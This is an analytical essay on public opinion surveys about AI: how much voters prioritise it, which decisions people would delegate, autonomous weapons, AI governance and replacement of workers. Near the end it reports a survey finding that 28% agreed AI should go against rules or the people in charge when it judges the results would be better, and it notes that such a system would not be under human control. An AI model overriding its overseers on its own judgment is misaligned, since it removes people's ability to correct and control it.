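People can support a policy without thinking about it much. For the 2023 study, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults from Prolific and adjusted the results to match the US population. Although 51% supported a pause on AI research, 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. Elsey and Moss warned that some answers on such a new subject might be "pseudo-opinions".

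Americans have become warier of AI since then, but it is still a low political priority for them. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues.

Jain's figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected AI to end humanity and ranked it among their top two issues. Roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. With such small, rounded numbers this is hardly a difference, so expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether people treated AI as a political priority. But this doesn't show that voters "don't care", because someone who can name only two issues may care a great deal about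 a third.

Polls before the midterm elections of November 2026 give a similar picture. Gallup found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war came first (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). AP-NORC found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to voters, and 93% named inflation and the cost of living, while 6% named AI or data centres.

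These results are compatible with AP-NORC's high figure for human control, because its respondents rated goals one at a time and could give several of them the highest rating. When a survey limits people to two or three issues, they have to choose between AI and concerns such as grocery prices. Fox News similarly reports that voters see AI regulation as urgent, but they can see it that way without basing their vote on it.

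Voters may also not know which party to reward. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who cares about human control but sees no difference between the candidates' positions on it has a good reason to vote on other issues. That could change. Of the voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue.

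### Which findings hold up

The preference for binding rules over leaving AI to companies and users depends least on wording. It appears in forced choices, in questions that give arguments on both sides, and against both strong and weak alternatives. Majority support for keeping powerful AI under human control is also fairly robust, since no measured distortion is large enough to eliminate it. The exact level of support is much less certain. An 86% result from an agree-or-disagree question might be nearer 70% in a tougher format, but nobody has yet asked about the off switch that way.

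Support for a ban depends on the alternative the question offers, and estimates of how many people expect extinction depend on the time limit it sets. Two polls taken months apart differed by 39 points on the share who expect AI to do more good than harm. None of these figures means much without the full question. In 2026, no poll that made Americans rank their concerns found AI near the top.

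## Which decisions are people willing to leave to AI?

Most Americans have used AI, but few would let it make important decisions about people on its own. In July 2026, Rutgers University found that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI have the last word on who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or on which patient has a medical procedure first. For each decision, 45% to 54% wanted no AI involvement.

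These positions are compatible, because someone who has AI draft a letter can read it before sending it, and so has delegated very little. Using AI also isn't always a choice, since 31% of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires it.

More people would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% accepting it for hiring and 26% for parole. About three-quarters also said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

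In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of adults said they would be unwilling to have an AI program as their direct supervisor, and 15% said they would be willing. People in households earning under $50,000 were more willing (20%) than people in richer households (11% to 13%).

### From payroll to nuclear weapons

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of decisions. The researchers recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific and kept 589 after excluding careless respondents and suspected bots. Each person rated 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Each average therefore comes from about 70 people, so small differences between uses mean little.

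Everyday office work, such as drafting emails and summarising meetings, scored above 4.9. In more sensitive areas, the score depended heavily on what the AI was doing:

| Area | More acceptable use | Less acceptable use |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Managing personal finances (4.25) | Trading stocks on someone's behalf (4.00) |
| Medicine | Drug discovery (4.89) | Surgery with no doctor present (1.90) |
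| Work | Monitoring employees' productivity (4.56) | Hiring without human review (2.73) |
| Policing | Watching public spaces for crime (4.35) | Conducting initial interrogations (2.46) |
| Weapons | Deciding to launch conventional bombs or missiles (1.34) | Deciding to launch nuclear bombs (1.31) |

Acceptance falls as the stakes rise, but it also varies by about three points within medicine, nearly as much as between office work and missiles. In work and policing, people minded AI monitoring them less than AI making decisions about them. For example, monitoring productivity scored 4.56, while deciding pay scored 3.58 and deciding promotions 3.64.

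The wording of the descriptions exaggerates the pattern. Several of the lowest-scoring ones specify that no human takes part, while most of the higher-scoring ones don't specify whether one does. Eriksson and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same decision with and without human review, so their scores can't separate the effect of high stakes from the effect of removing the human.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a Pew Research Center survey (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), asked a probability sample of 5,023 adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in ten areas. Majorities said it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74%), detecting financial crime (70%), developing drugs (66%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). But 47% said it should play no role in selecting jurors, and 60% said the same of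 governing the country, which the next section covers.

Respondents most often rejected AI for advising people about their faith in God (73% said it should play no role) and judging whether two people could fall in love (66%). Opposition did not consistently rise with the harm a mistake could cause. Only 22% wanted AI kept out of identifying suspects, even though a mistaken identification can put an innocent person in prison and a bad romantic match may do little harm.

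Eriksson and colleagues found the same thing. Only a third of their participants called it risky to rely on AI for spiritual guidance, compared with 79% for managing personal finances. Yet spiritual guidance scored lower, at 3.03 against 4.25. People seem to keep some matters for themselves because they are personal, regardless of the risk.

The phrase "small role" in Pew's question could mean anything from sorting photographs to naming a culprit, so the 61% who accept AI in identifying suspects may still expect a detective to check every match.

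### Agents that ask first

Around eight in ten survey respondents preferred AI agents that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes the agents slower, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The report's examples of such settings were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics. The finding comes from the sixth round of the nonprofit's international Global Dialogues surveys, which questioned more than 1,000 people in 2025.

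Participants also wanted a way to recover from mistakes. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% wanted a person to step in when it makes an error. Three-quarters of participants considered automatic refunds for AI-caused financial mistakes very important, and hardly anyone had yet let an agent handle their money. (The findings also informed a forum on agents at Stanford, which a later section covers.)

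The question about permission is better than most because it mentions a drawback, slowness. But slowness is minor compared with having to answer forty requests a day, and someone who starts tapping "approve" without reading has given up most of the control the requests were meant to provide. The write-up also includes little detail about how the organisers chose participants, so the eight-in-ten figure is only a rough guide to world opinion.

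People are comfortable switching AI off, even over its objections, but they don't equate control with making AI do anything its user wants. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, an organisation shutting down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing scored 5.24 for acceptability, among the higher scores on the list. Deleting a personal AI companion that asks not to be "killed" scored 4.75. Forcing a personal AI to perform tasks it was programmed to refuse scored only 2.64.

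### When the machine is better

Most polls about delegation don't specify how good the AI is. Quinnipiac University did in one question, which asked whom people would rely on to read medical scans if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 81% chose AI and a human together and 14% chose a human alone. AI alone got no more than 5% in any age, income or party group.

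The 14% apparently preferred the less accurate reader, unless they didn't believe the premise. The 81% are harder to interpret, because many of them probably assumed that two readers would catch more than one reader would, in which case they were asking for the most accurate result.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where the AI was better, adding a human tended to lower performance. A patient who wants both a doctor and an AI to read a scan for greater accuracy could therefore get a less accurate reading than the AI alone would give.

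Besides reading the scan, a doctor can explain the result, notice that the scan belongs to somebody else, and take responsibility for a mistake. Quinnipiac didn't ask whether people would still want a doctor if her involvement made the reading less accurate. Their answers would show much more clearly why they want a doctor involved.

### Weapons

Most people opposed autonomous weapons years before chatbots became popular. In 2018, a poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots found 61% opposed across 26 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports 61% opposed and 21% in support in a later poll for the campaign, which surveyed 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) puts opposition in that later poll at 62%. The sponsor of both polls, which Human Rights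 Watch co-founded, campaigns against these weapons.

The question was still reasonably fair. According to Human Rights Watch, it described weapons capable of "independently selecting targets and attacking those targets without human intervention" and contrasted them with drones whose targets humans choose. It gave no arguments for or against the weapons, but it mentioned that the United Nations was reviewing their "strategic, legal and moral implications", which may have suggested a problem.

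In early 2026, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, a deadline to grant the military broader access or lose a $200 million contract. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic refused to drop its conditions that the models not be used in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it wanted neither. DW reported that a Pentagon spokesman said publicly that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", but would not let any company dictate the terms of operational decisions. Both sides publicly accepted some human involvement but disagreed about who could require it.

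On 25 February, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that usually argues against heavy regulation of technology. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. Less than two weeks later, Morning Consult asked 2,200 adults a similar question for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 73% supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered system can take a life, and about 13% opposed it. The two sponsors have different leanings but got similar answers, which makes it less likely that either of them shaped the result.

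But when the advocacy group's poll asked whether AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a human life, 29% agreed, although only 13% opposed requiring human approval. Some respondents may have been thinking of rare cases, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Others may have been confused by the answer choices, which ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" although the question called for yes or no. A respondent could easily have ticked "strongly agree" to mean that a human should make the final decision. The 16-point difference is also about as large as the effect Schuman and Presser found from people's habit of agreeing with survey statements. The 29% therefore probably overstates support for letting AI weapons decide to kill.

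Republicans and Democrats disagree, however, about whether AI should select military targets. Quinnipiac University found that 36% of adults supported the military using AI for this and 51% opposed it. Among Republicans, 56% were in favour, compared with 20% of Democrats. Someone can support this and still want a human to approve each strike, and many Republicans must hold both views. Target selection is also the more pressing question in practice, because armed forces already use AI to help with it (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*). A person who approves a target from an AI-generated list makes the final decision, but how much she actually decides depends on how long she has and what she can check.

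ITIF also asked what the United States should do about AI-controlled weapons. Only 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, while 49% wanted to research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even research.

Opinion on the dispute itself was less settled. ITIF found that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict military uses, while 29% thought they should have to give the military full access. When Americans for Responsible Innovation included a compromise as an option, 41% chose negotiating limits or safeguards, 12% would require the company to allow the uses, and 31% weren't sure. More than half of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

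### Why people don't want machines to decide

People might resist leaving decisions to AI because they think it gets things wrong, because nobody is held responsible for its mistakes, because it can't feel, or because they believe a person should decide, however good the AI is.

Doubts about accuracy matter, since people are most doubtful about AI in the decisions they least want to give it. YouGov (2026) asked Americans in the spring how AI compares with professionals at various tasks. For translation, 47% said AI was better and 19% said it was worse. The figures were 22% and 38% for diagnosing medical conditions, 12% and 50% for choosing job candidates, and 10% and 57% for judging court cases.

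However, many people who rate AI highly still don't want it to decide. 43% thought AI was at least as good as professionals at diagnosis, and 32% thought the same about choosing job candidates. Yet only 3% of Quinnipiac's respondents would rely on AI alone for a scan, and fewer than 10% of Rutgers' would let it make the final hiring decision. These figures come from different surveys with different questions, but that doesn't explain gaps this large.

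People who say AI is worse than professionals may not always mean it is less accurate. When YouGov asked about AI's abilities now and in a decade, the share rating it worse than professionals fell only from 57% to 52% for judging court cases, and from 58% to 56% for complex ethical decisions. By contrast, Gallup found that opinions of AI's driving, financial advice and medical advice had all improved since 2023. People seem ready to revise their view of AI where results are easy to check, but many may doubt that a machine could ever handle ethical decisions.

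In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray report nine studies of moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were averse to machines making these decisions, even when the decisions turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried to reduce it by limiting the machine to giving advice, making it seem more capable of feeling, and making it seem more expert. Some of these changes helped, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

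AI's lack of feeling can't be the main objection everywhere. Comforting someone surely takes more feeling than shortlisting job applicants, yet in the study by Eriksson and colleagues, relying on AI for emotional support in a personal crisis scored 4.25, on the acceptable side of neutral, while letting AI hire without human review scored 2.73.

People do not automatically prefer a human decision-maker. Berkeley Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels (2022) found that people expect algorithms to maximise some measurable outcome, and dislike this when a decision involves a moral trade-off. But they also objected to human employees making such decisions if the employees had been trained to maximise outcomes. So part of the objection is to this way of deciding, whether a human or an algorithm uses it.

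Eriksson and colleagues make it possible to compare several of these explanations. Before rating each use of AI, participants ticked which of five descriptions fitted it: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. The researchers then built a formula that predicts a use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each description. For uses by organisations it is:

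acceptability = 5.92 − 2.62 × unnatural − 2.27 × dishonest − 1.64 × risky − 0.99 × reduces accountability + 1.05 × beneficial

For hiring without human review, 51% ticked unnatural, 27% dishonest, 64% risky, 68% reduces accountability and 45% beneficial. The formula gives 2.72, and the actual score was 2.73. It can also break down why people find some uses so much worse than others. Using AI to manage salary payments scored 4.22, and the formula attributes the lower predicted scores for hiring and nuclear weapons to these differences:

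| Description | Hiring without human review | Deciding to launch nuclear bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural | −0.66 | −0.94 |
| Dishonest | −0.39 | −0.64 |
| Risky | −0.23 | −0.72 |
| Less beneficial | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Reduces accountability | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Total predicted difference from payroll | −1.40 | −2.78 |

Accountability explains almost none of why people accept AI payroll but reject AI launching nuclear bombs, because 60% of participants thought the first reduces accountability and 64% thought the same of the second. People may well still worry about accountability. The view that a use of AI is "unnatural" contributes most in both cases.

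The formula accounts for 91% of the variation in acceptability across all 100 items, even when it predicts each one from the other 99. That figure is inflated because the same people ticked the descriptions and gave the ratings, and someone who dislikes an idea may tick every bad description on offer. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted each use and people who rejected it, and the share explained fell to 47%. "Unnatural" is also vague, since it could mean a lack of feeling, a belief that a person should decide, or just unfamiliarity.

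People mention accountability more when they give their own reasons. Amnesty International USA reports that, of those who opposed autonomous weapons in the 2018 poll, 66% were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines shouldn't be allowed to kill, and 54% that they would be unaccountable. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the worry about accountability. Participants were paid according to the dice rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but 12% to 16% were honest when they could set an AI system a broad goal, such as maximising profit.

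The evidence that people think some decisions belong to humans, however good the machine, is strongest for the gravest decisions. 66% wouldn't allow machines to kill, and in Bigman and Gray's studies people remained averse to machines making decisions even when the outcomes were good. For routine matters and much of medicine, doubts about accuracy may be enough to explain people's caution, and those doubts should fade if AI keeps improving.

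### Does familiarity change people's minds?

People with more experience of AI tend to find its uses more acceptable. The correlation in the study by Eriksson and colleagues was a modest 0.22, and the causation could run either way, since people who approve of AI are more likely to try it. Participants reported more experience of AI hiring without human review than of most other uses on the list, but they still found it clearly unacceptable.

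What people do with AI can also differ from what they say they want. Relying on AI for medical advice without consulting a professional scored 2.98, on the unacceptable side of neutral. But the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had used AI for medical information in the past week, and about as many had acted on an AI answer without checking it. The figures come from a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 adults in May 2026. Some of the unchecked answers were no doubt about minor matters such as recipes. Still, people who act on an answer without checking it let the AI make the final decision, even if nobody formally gave it that authority.

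## Would people rather be governed by AI than by politicians?

Some survey results seem to contradict the demand for human control. *How the World Lives with AI* summarizes the 2025 results of Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys run by the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. It reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. But hardly anyone in a later round of the same surveys wanted AI to make community decisions for them. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing AI with politicians, whom most participants don't trust.

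### What the 58% measures

One of the organisers' own posts has a more dramatic version. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, 58% of participants agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives. That is a mistake. The summary of the index report gives 58% for trust and 37% for decisions, and the individual rounds bear it out. About 38% agreed with the statement about decisions in round four, 38% in round six and 36.6% in round nine. (The review also counts over 10,000 participants in six rounds, when the sample sizes add up to about 6,500.)

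The index report matches each figure to the right question, but its wording is also loose. Participants rated chatbots and politicians separately and didn't have to choose between them. In round four, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. At least 30% (58 minus 28) must therefore trust their chatbot but not elected officials. The share who trust their chatbot more could be well above that, because people who distrust both may still distrust one less.

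Other write-ups give slightly different levels of trust in chatbots, from 50% in the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* to 56.6% reported by the project's research director, Agnew. Either way, only family doctors and public research institutions rank above chatbots.

Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) calls the comparison between chatbots and officials "a bit of an apples-to-oranges comparison". Officials have to make unpopular decisions, such as closing a library to balance a budget, and chatbots have never had to. People who use a chatbot to help with a letter can trust it for that without having any view on whether it should set taxes.

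### Who takes part in the Global Dialogues

About 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries take part in each round. They come from Prolific, the paid research website that also supplied participants for several of the American studies described earlier. Banks (2025) explains the procedure in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, a case study on Prolific's own site. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region places in proportion to its population. If Southeast Asia has 8.5% of the world's people, it gets 8.5% of the places. Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country where it has many members. Where it has few, anyone in the region can take a place until none are left.

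Participants then spend about 30 minutes on Remesh, an online platform that translates between seven languages. They answer questions, write their own views and vote on what others have written.

The organisers called this "a representative sample of the globe" in their 2025 summary, but described round nine as "not a nationally representative opinion poll". Its participants were mostly urban, 67% were under 35, and all had reliable internet access. There were 1,103 participants across 69 countries, an average of 16 per country.

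Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, a paper from the organisers' own team, measured how far the first seven rounds were from matching the world's population. The score is

1 − ½ × Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ is its share of the population. A sample with 60% women, drawn from a population with 50%, would score 1 − ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9. The Global Dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.34 when Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age at once. That last test is very demanding, since it has 2,699 groups, and even an ideally chosen sample of 1,000 would score about 0.79.

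Hadfield also calculated that correcting the imbalance by weighting would reduce the effective sample in an average round from 1,075 people to 189, which would widen the margin of error from about ±3 points to about ±7. Weighting also can't correct for groups that have nobody in the sample.

People on Prolific may not have the same attitudes to AI as the general public. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compared 1,510 Americans from Prolific with 1,099 from the polling company Ipsos in late 2024. The two samples' attitudes to AI differed substantially, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

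About half of Global Dialogues participants use AI daily by choice, and American surveys suggest that heavy users are more hopeful about AI than other people. So the Global Dialogues probably overstate the world's trust in chatbots. By the same reasoning, when these participants refuse to let AI decide something, the general public would probably refuse too.

### What people said in round nine

In round nine, held in 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people how they would most like their community's decisions handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide.

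The organisers also asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Participants could vote on each other's explanations, and one of the most popular was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it.

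In the same round, 36.6% of people surveyed agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. At most about one in ten of those who agreed chose AI as the decision-maker for their community.

Only 8.4% of participants wanted a human to decide on their behalf, so the low figure for AI doesn't mean they preferred politicians. Of the 12% who wanted to leave decisions to someone or something else, about three in ten chose AI, not far below the 36.6%. That comparison is weak evidence because it rests on roughly 130 people, but it suggests that the 3.7% is so low partly because people dislike having anyone decide for them.

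About a third of participants were outside the 65.8% who said "never" to AI making the rules, and they could largely be the same people who think AI would do better than their representatives. Not saying "never" is much weaker than wanting AI to make the rules, but these results don't rule out a sizeable minority who could be persuaded to support it.

People drew finer distinctions when the organisers asked about particular jobs:

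| What AI would do | Share comfortable or in favour |
|---|---|
| Look for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Apply existing rules to get a quick answer, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Write their arguments for them | 30.6% |
| Represent their arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in their place | 9.5% |

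A third would let AI apply a rule that people have already made. The AI would then be making a real decision, but people would keep the power to change the rule. Far fewer want AI's findings to become the basis for new rules.

One result from 2025 is harder to reconcile with human control. In *Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that 28% agreed with a statement that AI should go against the rules, or the people in charge, when it concludes that this would bring better results. An AI system that does this is not under human control. The result needs some caution because the statement invites people to assume that the outcome really would be better, and because it appears in the same list as the mistaken 58%. It is also hard to reconcile with round six, where most people wanted AI agents to ask permission first.

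### Algorithms in parliament

Europeans gave similar answers before chatbots became popular. In January 2019, IE University in Spain polled 2,500 adults in several European countries, and a quarter said they would prefer AI to politicians for decisions about running their country. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, Diego Rubio, who directed the research centre responsible, attributed this to growing mistrust of governments and politicians. Respondents still expected governments to protect them from the disruption that technology might cause.

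IE University's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) asked Europeans about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving "those seats" to an algorithm that would have access to people's data "to maximise your interests". It found 51% in favour, but only 16% strongly. The headline was that over half of Europeans supported replacing their parliamentarians with algorithms, though the question proposed replacing only some of them. Someone who just wanted fewer politicians could also say yes, and the wording assumed that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests.

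The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows*. With about 250 people per country, national results such as 66% support in Spain and 31% in Britain could each be off by about six points through chance alone.

The same Europeans were less keen on AI when the decision concerned them personally. IE University told them that AI is often more accurate than humans, then asked whether they would rather have AI or a human make various decisions. About a third chose AI for approving a work visa, a quarter for a mortgage, and no more than a fifth for bail or a medical diagnosis. So at least 18% of Europeans must have supported giving seats in parliament to an algorithm but preferred a human to decide on their visa. Some of them may have reasoned that humans would outvote an algorithm in parliament, while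 one at the visa office would make the final decision. Even so, this combination of answers would be strange for anyone who strongly wanted to be governed by AI.

IE University has since asked about other kinds of delegation. In 2024, 34% of Europeans aged 18 to 34 said they would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf, according to India Education Diary's *67% of Europeans fear AI manipulation in elections*. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, 90% preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. These questions differ too much for the answers to show a trend.

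The closest recent counterpart to the parliament question comes from a US survey of 1,496 likely voters under 40, which Rasmussen Reports conducted between 31 October and 2 November 2025 for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) shows that 41% favoured taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI system control of most public policy decisions, while 49% were opposed, including 34% who were strongly opposed. The question began with the statement that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians, which is missing from the version The Washington Times (2025) quoted.

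Rasmussen also found that 36% supported letting AI determine people's constitutional rights and 35% supported giving it control of all the world's largest militaries. Support for military control was oddly close to support for letting AI run public policy. Each question opened with a complaint about how humans are doing and then offered AI as the remedy, so some respondents may have been agreeing with the complaint.

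### A wish for AI rule, a protest, or a request for advice?

Support for AI depends heavily on what it would replace:

| Survey | Alternative to AI | Support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, Europeans, 2021 | Some members of parliament | 51% |
| Rasmussen Reports, American voters under 40, 2025 | Most lawmakers | 41% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, round nine, 2026 | Elected representatives (who could decide better) | 36.6% |
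| IE University, Europeans, 2021 | A human deciding on a work visa | about 33% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, round nine, 2026 | A human deciding, or deciding for oneself | 3.7% |

Almost nobody chooses AI government when they could decide for themselves, which suggests that few people want it. The statement about better decisions doesn't mention who should decide, so Dana, the dispatcher, might well think that software would make better decisions than her congressman and still want to vote. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of a random sample of Americans, 60% said AI should play no role in governing the country. The best estimate is therefore that a few per cent of people want AI rule and a larger group are at least open to it.

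Protest against politicians explains more of the results. In Pew Research Center's *Views of elected officials* (2025), people in 25 countries rated their elected officials fairly negatively, and in round six of the Global Dialogues, representatives ranked near the bottom for trust. The Dialogues' organisers guess that people are "not necessarily handing over moral authority to machines" and are responding to whatever seems reliable. The Heartland Institute's Donald Kendal likewise attributed the Rasmussen results to young voters' belief that the system is failing them.

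But protest can't be the whole explanation, because chatbots outrank faith leaders and corporations as well as politicians. In the American poll, 55% of young conservatives supported AI policymaking, according to The Heartland Institute's *41% of Young Voters Support Giving Artificial Intelligence Sweeping Government Powers* (2025). The president was a Republican at the time, so they had less reason than most to protest against those in office, though plenty of conservatives dislike government whoever runs it.

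*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, reports that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This seems to count even more against the protest explanation, which might predict that disillusioned citizens would see AI as a rescue. However, the OECD asked about AI that government agencies would use. Someone who distrusts the government has good reason to distrust its software, and might feel quite differently about software that replaced it.

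The desire for advice has the most direct support, because round nine offered it as an answer and half the participants chose it. Participants also preferred AI's help to a human's in several areas. For decisions on spending local taxes or resources, 47.8% wanted help from AI and 28.0% from a human. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if AI sent them a report on how it would affect their household. That figure is surely inflated, since saying yes is easier than giving up an evening to attend. People also stay away for reasons other than a lack of information, and 48.7% said a main obstacle was that their view would not change anything.

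Most people who rate AI above politicians are probably expressing a mix of low regard for politicians and satisfaction with a tool they use every day, and they can feel both without wanting AI in charge.

### How to tell these motives apart

The Global Dialogues data are open to anyone and may already contain part of the answer. An analyst could check whether the people who think AI would make better decisions are mostly those who distrust their representatives. If people who trust their representatives agree almost as often, protest can't be the main motive.

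Researchers could learn more by asking a probability sample whether AI should decide some public question, and randomly varying who would decide it otherwise: elected politicians, judges, citizens chosen by lot, or all voters in a referendum. If support for AI is mainly a protest against politicians, it should fall sharply when the alternative is anyone else.

They could also vary how much power the AI system would have. In one version it would only make recommendations. In another its decisions would stand unless parliament overruled them, and in a third nobody could overrule or remove it. People who only want an adviser should stop saying yes as its power grows, and those who still say yes to the third version do want to be governed by AI.

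Finally, surveys should tell some respondents who would build and run the system. Agnew reports that only 34.6% of Global Dialogues participants trust AI companies, so people who like the idea of an impartial AI in parliament may like it less if they know a company would be behind it.

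## Do people accept being replaced by AI?

Many Americans would let AI replace workers once it does the work better, but they are much less willing to let it replace carers. Nobody seems to have asked the public directly whether AI should be allowed to replace humanity. Indirect evidence suggests most people would oppose this, though some well-known technologists think people should accept it.

People would lose different things depending on whom AI replaces. A worker whose job goes to AI loses her income and perhaps her pride, and money can make up for some of that. When software replaces a nurse or a friend, someone loses a relationship, even if the software performs every task just as well. If AI replaced humanity altogether, there might be nobody left to receive compensation.

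### Workers and carers

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 65% of American adults called eliminating dangerous jobs a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to. At least 26% (65 plus 61, minus 100) said both. They could welcome machines taking over mining and still fear the job losses if machines took over accounting. Neither question specified what would happen to the workers, so the answers couldn't capture views like those of Dana, the freight dispatcher, who would give up her job for a decent payout but would otherwise fight to keep it.

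For *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents supported automating 30% of them given what AI could do at the time, and 58% when asked to suppose that AI did the work better and more cheaply than people. So for many jobs the objection was that AI wasn't good enough yet.

People still rejected automating about 12% of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, because they found it morally repugnant. These occupations may employ more than 12% of workers, since home care is one of the largest occupations in the United States.

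In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, relying on AI for emotional support in a personal crisis scored just above neutral for acceptability. People objected more to automating therapists, perhaps because that takes a person away. Someone who turns to a chatbot for support may still have friends or family to talk to.

Better chatbots may not settle this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. It compares, for example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion chatbot company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman doesn't dispute Kuyda's evidence that the chatbot reduced loneliness, but he questions whether relief from an artificial partner is the good people wanted. Across the interviews, values and definitions mattered more in debates about relationships than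 in debates about jobs, where guests mostly disagreed about what would happen and why. Podcast guests aren't the public, but their debates divide in much the same way as the answers Friis and Riley got.

### Reasons not to build superhuman AI

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, most people wanted superhuman AI withheld at least until it is proven safe. Respondents were also asked whether each of six possible results of building it was a good reason not to. The last two columns compare people who scored high and low on the survey's quiz about what AI can already do.

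| Possible result | All adults | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Humanity goes extinct | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI replaces human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| Power concentrates in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| Systems improve beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 52% |
| Human society and values are transformed | 61% | 66% | 50% |

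The top five outcomes are within two points of each other, so the survey doesn't show which of them worries people most. Extinction would be far worse than the others, but respondents judged only whether each outcome was a good reason to hold back, not how bad it would be. Many respondents probably had one general attitude to superhuman AI and applied it to the whole list.

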